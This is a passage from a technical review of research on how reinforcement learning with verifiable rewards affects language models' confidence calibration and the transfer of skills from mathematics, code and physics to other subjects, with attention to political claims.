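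In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. If confident attempts are right more often than hesitant ones, the update that best improves accuracy also raises confidence. In an overconfident model, better calibration calls for lower confidence, so the two aims conflict. Calibration can still improve, because the same update raises accuracy, and if accuracy rises faster than confidence, the gap between them shrinks.

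Ma and colleagues also argue that a model trained only for correctness ends up putting all its probability on a single successful attempt. This is too strong as a theorem, since a model that spreads its probability over several correct attempts gets the same reward. But the reward doesn't prevent this collapse, which would be a problem for researchers who measure confidence by repeating a question, because a model that always gives the same answer looks certain whether or not the answer is right.

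### Rewarding an honest figure

The obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues do this with a method they call RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

reward = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability *p* of being correct, *z* averages *p*, and the Brier score averages (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), as the first section showed. Subtracting one from the other gives

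expected reward = *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

which is highest when *q* equals *p*. A model with a 30% chance of being right now earns 0.09 on average if it says 30%, nothing if it says 60%, and −0.40 if it claims to be certain. An honest model earns *p*², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be correct, so it still does best by giving its best answer.

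That last property depends on the choice of penalty. If the Brier score were the whole reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. Under RLCR this earns 0, less than the *p*² that an honest answer earns on average. Damani and colleagues warn that the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, doesn't give the same protection. If it replaced the Brier score in RLCR, a model could do better by being wrong on purpose. An honest answer at 30% confidence would earn an average of 0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7, or about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would still earn 0.

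Ma and colleagues argue that a single combined reward still trades off accuracy against calibration. Their alternative, DCPO, rewards the model for correct working and answers, and separately for stating a confidence close to a target. The target combines whether that attempt was right with the share of the group's attempts that were right. Across five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO cut the average ECE of Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, from 0.435 to 0.128. Its accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO and beat that of RLCR by 4.3%.

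Both methods calibrate a model's stated confidence to its answer key. This is harmless in mathematics, but if the key were politically slanted, the model's confidence would reflect how likely its answer is to agree with the people who wrote the key, rather than how likely it is to be correct.

### Before and after training on mathematics

The most direct evidence on ordinary RLVR comes from Ma and colleagues, who tested one model before and after it. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, with its thinking mode switched off. During training, they tested it on a 2024 mathematics competition with 30 problems, sampling eight answers to each. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so by the end the model was almost equally confident in all its answers. Since ECE can fall just because accuracy has risen, Ma and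 colleagues tracked only the part of the error from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The test was small, however, and covered only mathematics.

Damani and colleagues also tested models on subjects outside their RLVR training. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no chat or reasoning training, on 15,000 mathematics problems. Ordinary RLVR raised its accuracy on mathematics from 56.1% to 72.9% and cut its ECE from 0.39 to 0.26. On five other test sets, covering trivia, common sense, science and questions about supplied paragraphs, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 52.5%, but ECE also rose, from 0.45 to 0.49. They trained a second copy on 20,000 questions about supplied paragraphs. Its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on that task but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on other tasks.

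After ordinary RLVR on mathematics, the model's confidence in its mathematics answers was closer to its accuracy because the accuracy had risen, but the confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On mathematics, it fell from 0.56 to 0.47 after the training.

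RLCR reached almost the same accuracy in mathematics (72.7%) with an ECE of 0.10, and its ECE on the other subjects was 0.25. Part of the improvement in calibration might have come from RLCR's instructions, which ask the model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a figure. Damani and colleagues tested this by giving the same instructions to the ordinary RLVR model trained on supplied paragraphs, and its ECE on other subjects fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The corresponding RLCR model had an ECE of 0.26 without the analysis and 0.21 with it, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

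Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question outside the training task and found that, even after RLCR, the model's stated confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. A model with this flaw could state 80% confidence in one conversation that a policy raised wages and 70% confidence in another that it lowered them.

Wang, Luo and colleagues made a broader comparison in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics by several methods, then tested each version on eight mathematics datasets and eight general ones. Most of the general datasets consist of factual questions, to be answered either from memory or from a supplied text.

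| Version of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | General: accuracy | General: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 44.0% | 0.324 |
| RLCR after CalibSFT | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

Ordinary RLVR again improved ECE in mathematics and worsened it elsewhere. The figures suggest this difference came mostly from accuracy, which rose in mathematics but not on the general questions, while confidence rose by similar amounts on both. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, average confidence was roughly accuracy plus ECE. By that estimate, confidence in mathematics rose from about 94% to 96%, while accuracy rose by five points. On the general questions, confidence rose from about 92% to 95%, while accuracy fell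 slightly.

This pattern is worrying for political facts because there is little reason to expect mathematics training to raise accuracy on them enough to offset a rise in confidence.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for the same model. With GRPO on mathematics, ECE in mathematics fell from 0.472 to 0.199 while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 70.6%. ECE fell by almost as much as accuracy rose, as it would if stated confidence had stayed at around 91%. Training on mathematics also reduced ECE on programming tasks from 0.418 to 0.315, and training on code improved calibration on mathematics. AUROC rose in every case, so stated confidence also became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

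Programming is similar to mathematics, though, and accuracy improved on both transfers. Wang and colleagues tested questions less similar to the training material, on which the training didn't improve accuracy. A question about immigration is probably more like theirs. Both studies started with Qwen3-8B, which was already a reasoning model, so their before-and-after comparisons measure the effect of an extra round of training.

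### Why high confidence is hard to train away

RLCR penalizes overconfidence, yet in the table above the trained model's ECE on general questions is still 0.312. Wang and colleagues trace much of the problem to how models state confidence before training. They sampled ten answers per question from three models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and found that fewer than 5% of the answers came with a stated confidence below 50%, and that wrong answers also came with high confidence.

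Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces. Suppose the true chance of being right is 40%, and the model gives its confidence as 95% in 98 attempts out of 100 and as 40% in the other two. In a group of eight attempts, there is an 85% chance (0.98⁸) that none gives 40%, which leaves nothing to compare the 95% with. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, the pressure towards a given confidence figure is proportional to how often the model already gives it. A rare figure therefore becomes more common only slowly, even if it is the right one.

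The models' stated confidence therefore changes only a little as problems get harder. After RLCR training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on one hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues' solution, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. The model then practises stating the whole range of confidence levels, but learns to imitate the reasoning only from correct answers. Starting RLCR from this fine-tuned model reduced its ECE on general questions from 0.312 to 0.182 and slightly raised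 its accuracy. That is a large improvement, but an average gap of 18 percentage points between confidence and accuracy would still mislead anyone who took the stated confidence literally.

Fan and colleagues blame having the model write its confidence as a number. The written figures clustered on a few values, which right and wrong answers shared. Their method, CREDO, computes confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens and trains those probabilities directly. They also recalculated the ordinary GRPO model's confidence by averaging over the digits it might have written, rather than using the one it wrote. This raised AUROC in mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 but barely changed ECE, which went from 0.199 to 0.192. The model apparently distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its written figures showed, but was still about as overconfident on average.

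### Confidence read from the answer token

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) measure confidence as the probability the model assigns to its final answer token, such as "A" or "Safe", rather than as a figure the model writes. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 by SFT and by GRPO, using 500 multiple-choice questions on common sense or 500 content-moderation examples. The GRPO training is a form of RLVR, but it used no mathematics. They tested each version on the same kind of data and on a related, unseen dataset.

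On the unseen moderation dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.155 before training, 0.068 after SFT and 0.135 after GRPO. In all twelve comparisons across models and datasets, calibration was best after SFT, second best after GRPO and worst before training. GRPO usually gave the highest accuracy, and Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of its small improvement in ECE to that accuracy, because the confidence values stayed close to 1. These results therefore show RLVR failing to correct existing overconfidence rather than adding to it.

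To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from the untrained models. Between 95% and nearly 100% of the answer tokens had a probability above 0.99, so GRPO had almost no low-confidence answers to reinforce. They then replaced the model's working on a question with working from another question that reached the opposite answer. In at least 92% of cases, the model switched to the answer in the substituted working, again with a probability close to 1. The working has already stated the conclusion by the time the model reaches the answer token, so the token's probability measures how clearly the working points to an answer and gives almost no information about whether the working is sound.

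The comparison with SFT is therefore weaker evidence against RLVR than it appears. The SFT models answered without reasoning first, so their uncertainty could appear only in the answer token. Testing a reasoning model on political claims by measuring the probability of "true" after it has reasoned would run into the same problem. That probability would be close to 100% for nearly every claim, including those on which the model had written a paragraph of doubts.

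### Outcomes that depend on chance

Unlike the answer to a sum, the result of an election or an experiment depends partly on chance. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested whether RLVR algorithms can teach a model to state probabilities for such outcomes. Here the reward did depend on the model's confidence, because it was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so the model should have earned the highest expected reward by stating its actual estimate.

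Bereket and Leskovec first ran a simulation with 20 categories of yes-or-no question, each with its own true rate of "yes". After training with standard GRPO, a tiny model assigned "yes" a probability of 99% in every category with a rate above one half and 1% in every category below it. Its ECE was 0.239. The ECE was only 0.005 with PPO, which trains a second model to predict the reward, and 0.002 with RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a particular gene would have a strong effect on a cell. GRPO had an ECE of 0.292, while PPO and RLOO had 0.04 or less, although accuracy was nearly identical for all the algorithms.

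GRPO caused this by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one attempt says 70% while another says 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores 0.25 more. If it doesn't, the 70% forecast scores 1.10 more. The 70% forecast therefore scores higher on average, by 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.15. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation always turns the better score into +1 and the worse into −1, so the 1.10 difference counts no more than the 0.25 difference. The 90% forecast then gets the +1 seven times out of ten, which teaches the model to exaggerate its confidence.

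When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, GRPO's ECE fell to 0.002 in the simulation and 0.036 in the gene experiment. Olmo 3's developers also omit the division, for other reasons. This flaw matters most when models are trained on forecasts. It can't explain all the overconfidence that follows mathematics training, where the usual reward ignores confidence and an answer's correctness isn't random.

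### Evidence that reasoning models are better calibrated

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) report the strongest results on the other side in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models, using two sets of trivia-style questions and four sets of exam questions. Each model had to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

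Higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement in calibration. On one of the trivia sets, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was right less often than the chat version (57% against 64%) but had a lower expected calibration error (0.209 against 0.246). The improvement also extended beyond mathematics, so the finding is directly relevant to factual questions.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' better calibration to what they call slow thinking, in which a model considers alternatives, checks itself and sometimes backtracks. They cut off the models' working at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the working went on, but the chat models' did not. They also edited one reasoning model's working to keep only the steps that led straight to its answer. Its expected calibration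 error (ECE) on the TriviaQA set rose from 0.042 to 0.161, although its accuracy hardly changed. Cutting only the passage in which the model reflected on its own confidence raised ECE to just 0.063.

The researchers then gave the chat models three examples of slow thinking to imitate, with no further training. Expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA fell for all three models, in GLM-4's case from 0.150 to 0.029. This is good evidence that thinking while answering can improve calibration by itself.

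Yoon and colleagues also compare Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off, which should be the cleanest test because the weights are the same. ECE on TriviaQA was 0.063 with thinking and 0.207 without. However, in the published tables, every figure for Qwen3 in thinking mode is identical to the figure for a different model, QwQ. One set was probably copied by mistake, so the experiment with imitated examples is safer evidence.

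*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) separates the stages of reasoning training more carefully. It compares chat models, models that had SFT on long reasoning examples, and models that had RLVR after that SFT. The RLVR was on code for the 14-billion-parameter model and on mathematics for the 32-billion-parameter one. The models' ECE on competition mathematics and on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and FreshQA, was as follows.

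| Model size and test | Chat model | SFT on reasoning | SFT, then RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, mathematics | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.222 |
| 14B, SimpleQA | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.705 |
| 14B, FreshQA | 0.436 | 0.523 | 0.514 |
| 32B, mathematics | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| 32B, SimpleQA | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| 32B, FreshQA | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |

Calibration improved at each stage on mathematics, and it also improved on science and logic. On factual questions, the models with reasoning SFT were worse calibrated than the chat models. RLVR recovered some of this loss, and nearly all of it at 32 billion parameters. The chat models skipped many more questions, but this doesn't explain the pattern, because it also appeared on the questions that both kinds of model attempted.

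The last two columns isolate the effect of RLVR, because the later model is a direct continuation of the earlier one. In them, RLVR on mathematics reduced overconfidence about facts, contrary to what Damani and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found. Overconfidence was still severe after training. The 32-billion-parameter models answered between 5% and 7% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, with a stated confidence of roughly 70%.

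Among much larger models, the reasoning model was also better calibrated on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.324 on SimpleQA, against 0.515 for the chat model DeepSeek-V3, and it also did better on FreshQA. The difference can't be credited to RLVR alone, because these are two products that may differ in other ways, and R1 was also more accurate on SimpleQA (29.7% against 21.4%).

### Why the studies disagree

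Much of the conflict comes from the papers making different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models that had been trained differently, while Damani and colleagues compared a model with an earlier version of itself. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than a chat model even if the last stage of its training made its calibration slightly worse. One of Yoon and colleagues' successful models, R1-Distill-Qwen, had only SFT on another model's reasoning and no RLVR of its own, so its good calibration isn't evidence of RLVR's direct effect.

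The models also did very different amounts of thinking. The ordinary RLVR model that Damani and colleagues trained on supplied paragraphs wrote only about 142 tokens per question on other subjects, and Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off. Neither model had much room for the alternatives and second thoughts that Yoon and colleagues found helpful. Formal-domain training may therefore affect calibration in two opposing ways. The reward does nothing to restrain confidence, but the training can also teach a model to think for longer, which improves its estimates.

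The result also depends on which kind of confidence is measured. Yaldiz and colleagues' method uses the probability of the answer token, and it would classify almost any reasoning model as extremely overconfident, because that token repeats a conclusion the model has already written in its working. The same model might state a sensible 65% if asked for a figure. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues.

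Results on factual questions still conflict. Zeng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both measured stated confidence before and after RLVR on mathematics, but ECE on these questions fell in Zeng and colleagues' study and rose in Wang and colleagues'. The starting models may explain the difference. Zeng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model had just had SFT on reasoning and was unusually overconfident about facts, so there was more to correct. Wang and colleagues started from a smaller model that had already had its reasoning training. This explanation is only a guess without an experiment that varies these factors one at a time.

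A better experiment would test one model before and after RLVR, with thinking on and off, and ask for its confidence each time. If the trained version were better calibrated than the original only with thinking on, the benefit would come from the time spent thinking. If it were worse calibrated than the original with thinking off, the reward would have caused the decline.

### The nearest thing to a political test

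None of the studies described so far used politically contested claims. General question sets such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA probably include some political facts, but the researchers don't report results for those facts separately or by which side each one favours.

The closest test is about climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels findings in its reports as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) hid the labels of 300 statements from these reports and asked models to supply them. The best reasoning model without a search tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right label 48.7% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model without reasoning training, was right 45.0% of the time. Three educated people with no expertise in climate science averaged 36.2%,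 and random guessing would give 25%.

Nearly all the models overestimated the experts' confidence, particularly for statements the experts had marked as low or medium confidence. Lacombe and colleagues then varied how long Gemini 2.5 Flash could think. More thinking helped up to a modest amount, but beyond that it made the model more overconfident. This result is about thinking time, not training. It fits with a smaller result from Yoon and colleagues, who forced models to keep thinking and found no reliable improvement in calibration.

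With a search tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score jumped to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than depth of reasoning. That is plausible for political facts too, where a model often needs a recent statistic more than a better argument. But the IPCC prints its confidence label directly after each statement, so a model that can search may have found the answer there, and the jump probably exaggerates how much search improves judgment.

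The test also measures whether a model agrees with experts about how certain a statement is, and there is no later outcome to check a "medium confidence" statement against. Because every statement comes from the IPCC, overconfidence and partisan lean are hard to tell apart. A model that overstates the certainty of findings about climate damage might be overconfident about everything, or it might favour the side that stresses climate risks. To find out which, researchers would also need to test it on equally uncertain statements that support the other side.

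## Which skills carry over from mathematics, code and physics

Training a model on mathematics, code and physics can improve its judgment of contested claims only if something it learns there carries over to other subjects. In the experiments described in the last section, calibration carried over unreliably. Accuracy is a more basic requirement, and the results on it were mixed. Several larger studies have directly measured whether accuracy carries over. Most of them are about training rather than thinking time, and none reports results on political questions.

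### From mathematics to general tests

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried over their gains better than models trained by SFT, but the models also differed in size, data and design. To compare the training methods more directly, they trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy by SFT to imitate the long reasoning of a larger Qwen model, and another by RLVR, using GRPO.

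Both copies became much better at mathematics. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 85.0% with SFT and to 87.8% with RLVR. On programming problems, the SFT copy's score fell from 29.7% to 21.9%, while the RLVR copy's rose to 40.6%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the SFT copy's score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the RLVR copy's stayed at about 70%.

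Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later got less encouraging results with the same base model and the same collection of problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, they used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, which is already a chat model, on 48,000 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after RLVR in both studies.

| Test | Qwen3-14B, 2025 study | Qwen3-14B, 2026 study | Gemma-3-12B, 2026 study |
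|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Medical exams (HEAD-QA) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
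| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on the training data, the test and the starting model. Gemma got worse at science and planning after the same mathematics training that improved Qwen. Gemma also gained only two points in mathematics, so it had less to transfer.

Some of the disagreement must come from how the two teams ran the tests. The untrained Qwen model scored 10.7% on planning in one study and 54.3% in the other, yet the trained versions scored almost the same in both. Most of the 55-point gain in the 2025 study therefore probably came from the model learning to answer in a form the scoring program could read. This matters for that study's main measure, the Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. Planning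 alone accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the RLVR copy's relative gain on the non-mathematical reasoning tests.

The test closest to political fact-checking is HaluEval, in which a model reads some background text, a question and a proposed answer, then judges whether the answer contains a falsehood. Qwen's score rose after training in one study and fell in the other. Both starting scores were below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no test, so many of the answers were probably in an unusable format. Cheng and colleagues give one example where format wasn't the problem. The question was whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first, and the background text dated *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844–1846. The proposed answer was *First for Women*, which the untrained model correctly flagged as false and the trained model accepted.

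The medical exam scores hardly changed in any of the three cases. Cheng and colleagues scored this test from the probability the model gave to each option, so the form of its answer couldn't affect the result. The scores are therefore fairly good evidence that mathematics training adds little medical knowledge. There is no obvious reason to expect it to add more knowledge about crime or wages.

### Law, medicine and finance

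*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked at subjects that depend on knowledge, comparing 18 published models with the models they were built from on 16 tests. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points on the kinds of task each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points on other kinds. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 points on a group of tests covering law, medicine, finance and fact-checking against tables.

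The published models had been trained in different ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They used GRPO to train three copies of a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters) on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-based questions. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 outside it. It improved at programming, so the loss came from the knowledge tests. The loss did not recur when they repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 outside it.

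Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to shared structure. Mathematics and programming problems both have a precise form and a definite sequence of steps, so practice at one helps with the other. A legal or financial question may instead require reading a long document, connecting scattered facts or judging conflicting evidence. If this is right, practice at mathematics and programming should help less with most political questions, because they are more like the legal and financial ones.

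But the copy trained on knowledge-based questions also got worse on the knowledge tests, while improving at mathematics. So this method didn't improve small models on these tests, whatever it trained them on. The tests may be part of the problem. One of the chat models scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions whose only answers are yes, no and maybe. Guessing at random would score about 33%, so the scoring probably rejected most of the model's answers for their format.

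### Code, puzzles and the form of an answer

Transfer is uneven even between formal subjects. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics, code or logic puzzles. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems raised the base version's MATH500 score from 56.4% to 76.0% and its average on two sets of logic puzzles from 9.1% to 24.1%. In programming, its score rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on one test but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on another. On Countdown, an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, it scored about 1% before the training and almost zero afterwards, mainly because it didn't use every number exactly once, as the rules require.

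Training on code lowered the base version's MATH500 score from 56.4% to 50.8% but raised the chat version's from 69.0% to 72.0%. Li and colleagues attribute the base version's losses to rigid formatting, which made its answers hard to extract. They also found that scores fell severely when the prompt template used in testing differed from the one used in training.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) separates format from reasoning more clearly. The training taught a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. The model's MATH500 score rose from 13% to 65%, but SFT alone brought it to 55%, largely by teaching the model the expected answer format. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the original model already formatted its answers correctly. SFT gave no improvement there, while RLVR raised accuracy from 83% to 88%, which is better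 evidence of transferred skill than the larger gain on MATH500.

Training on mathematics seems to transfer comparatively well to other domains. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates guaranteed minimum accuracy for models trained on one of four domains and tested on another. Nine of the twelve pairings improved on the original model, and training on mathematics transferred best. But other training can transfer just as well. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 text-based games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems, then tested them on 3,100 reasoning puzzles. The original model solved 56.0% of the puzzles, compared with 63.5% after training on games, 62.3% after mathematics and 59.0% after programming.

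Training on other subjects can also improve a model's mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning on general chat requests, only 4.4% of which concerned mathematics or statistics, scored 79.2% on MATH500. A version trained on mathematics scored 79.8%. Some of the apparent benefit of mathematics training may therefore come from reinforcement learning on almost any subject. If a model's political answers improved after mathematics training, researchers would need to compare it with a copy trained on another subject to find out whether the mathematics contributed.

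### Physics

The evidence on physics is thin. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026), models practised on problems generated with a physics simulator. Their scores on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad rose by up to 7 points, and one model also improved on two mathematics tests. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025) also reports better mathematics after physics training, but it used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Physics problems are full of algebra, so the mathematics gains in both papers show transfer only between closely related skills.

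In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding physics problems to RLVR on mathematics gave better results in law, engineering and chemistry than mathematics alone. The law result is interesting because law has little in common with physics. It could come from training on more varied problems rather than from physics specifically, and a comparison with another added subject would help settle that.

### Why reinforcement learning usually does less damage than imitation

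SFT trains a model on examples from other sources, so it can push the model towards words and methods it would rarely have used. RLVR trains the model on its own attempts, which researchers call "on-policy" data, so the updates mostly strengthen what it already does.

*RL's Razor* (2025) connects this to forgetting, the loss of skills the model had before. It measures how far training moves a model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities *p* that the trained model gives to possible outputs with the original model's probabilities *q*:

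KL = Σ *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

The more training changed the model's outputs on the new task, the more the model forgot elsewhere. Reinforcement learning reached the same performance as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with less change. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) suggests that the source of the training text explains the difference, because SFT also caused much less forgetting when the model itself wrote fresh examples during training.

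Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why RLVR can still do harm, in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose that it calculates from given figures 50% of the time, deduces from stated premises 30% of the time and compares the reliability of sources 20% of the time. Only the first two strategies solve mathematics problems. In the limiting case, RLVR removes the third and keeps the other two in their original ratio, giving 62.5% and 37.5%. The KL divergence from the original model is ln(1 ÷ 0.8), or 0.22. SFT on examples from a teacher that always deduces would make the model deduce every time, with a KL divergence of ln(1 ÷ 0.3), or 1.20.

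When a political question calls for calculation, the RLVR model picks the right strategy more often than the original model (62.5% against 50%), while the SFT model never does. When the question calls for comparing sources, neither trained model picks the right strategy, though the original would have done so one time in five. The size of these changes depends on how similar the new question looks to the training problems, and if the model represents the two as unrelated, its preferences don't change. On this account, mathematics training could therefore help with a table of crime figures, harm an assessment of conflicting studies, or affect neither.

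Some direct evidence supports the account. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 mathematics, science and programming questions and used another language model to classify the strategies. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear among the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These may be rare strategies that training made more common, since 16 samples can easily miss them.

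The comparison with SFT has two weaknesses. First, Cheng and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each update) 50 times higher for SFT than for RLVR, which might account for some of the damage. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the learning rate and the source of the text separately, in experiments where a weaker model learned from a stronger one, and found that forgetting depended on the learning rate. Second, both of Cheng and colleagues' SFT models scored zero on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test. Forgotten facts alone would not explain this, because a model that had forgotten them would still get some answers right by guessing.

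Huan and colleagues also measured how far training shifted the models' internal activity. On mathematics, the shift was 8.5 after RLVR and 19.2 after SFT on long worked solutions. The SFT copy did much worse on the conversational and instruction-following tests, but the shifts there were nearly equal (36.9 after RLVR and 38.2 after SFT). The size of the shift evidently doesn't fully explain the difference in performance.

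### Better answers without better error detection

If RLVR mainly selects among existing strategies, a model could answer more accurately without becoming better at recognising mistakes. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for this inside 13 versions of a small Olmo 2 model (1 billion parameters) saved during RLVR, using school arithmetic problems. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Even the earliest version solved 94.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, so it rarely lacked the ability to solve them.

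Bangera and Gupta then planted errors in the model's working, for instance by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. The classifiers' AUROC (0.5 is chance) stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across all 13 versions of the model, so the errors had become no easier to detect. A similar classifier could tell early versions from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the intermediate steps.

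The title claims too much for a result from one small model whose accuracy rose by three points. The earliest version tested had already been through 200 steps of RLVR, so the study would have missed any improvement during those steps. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that rewarding correct arithmetic makes a model better at noticing errors in arguments generally. If the model doesn't get better at noticing errors even in arithmetic, it is unlikely to get better at noticing the flaws in a badly designed study of immigration.

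### Formal logic and ordinary language

Some habits from mathematics may carry over to political questions they don't suit. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So "crime did not rise in 2025" implies "if crime rose in 2025, immigration was the cause", an inference hardly anyone would accept in conversation.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 short inferences, including 120 on which formal logic and everyday judgment disagree. Reasoning models were almost perfect where the two agree and tended to give the logical answer where they disagree. On inferences that are valid but sound wrong, the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B gave the everyday answer 2.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the chat version prompted to reason step by step. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figures were 22.5%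 and 42.5%.

The models were less literal when told to consider what people would naturally infer. The study scored models from +1 (always following logic) to −1 (always following everyday judgment). With this instruction, the Olmo reasoning model's score fell from +0.36 to −0.50, below its chat counterpart's −0.37. The scores of OpenAI's two gpt-oss reasoning models fell only to about zero. Some models therefore use the formal reading by default, but users can change this.

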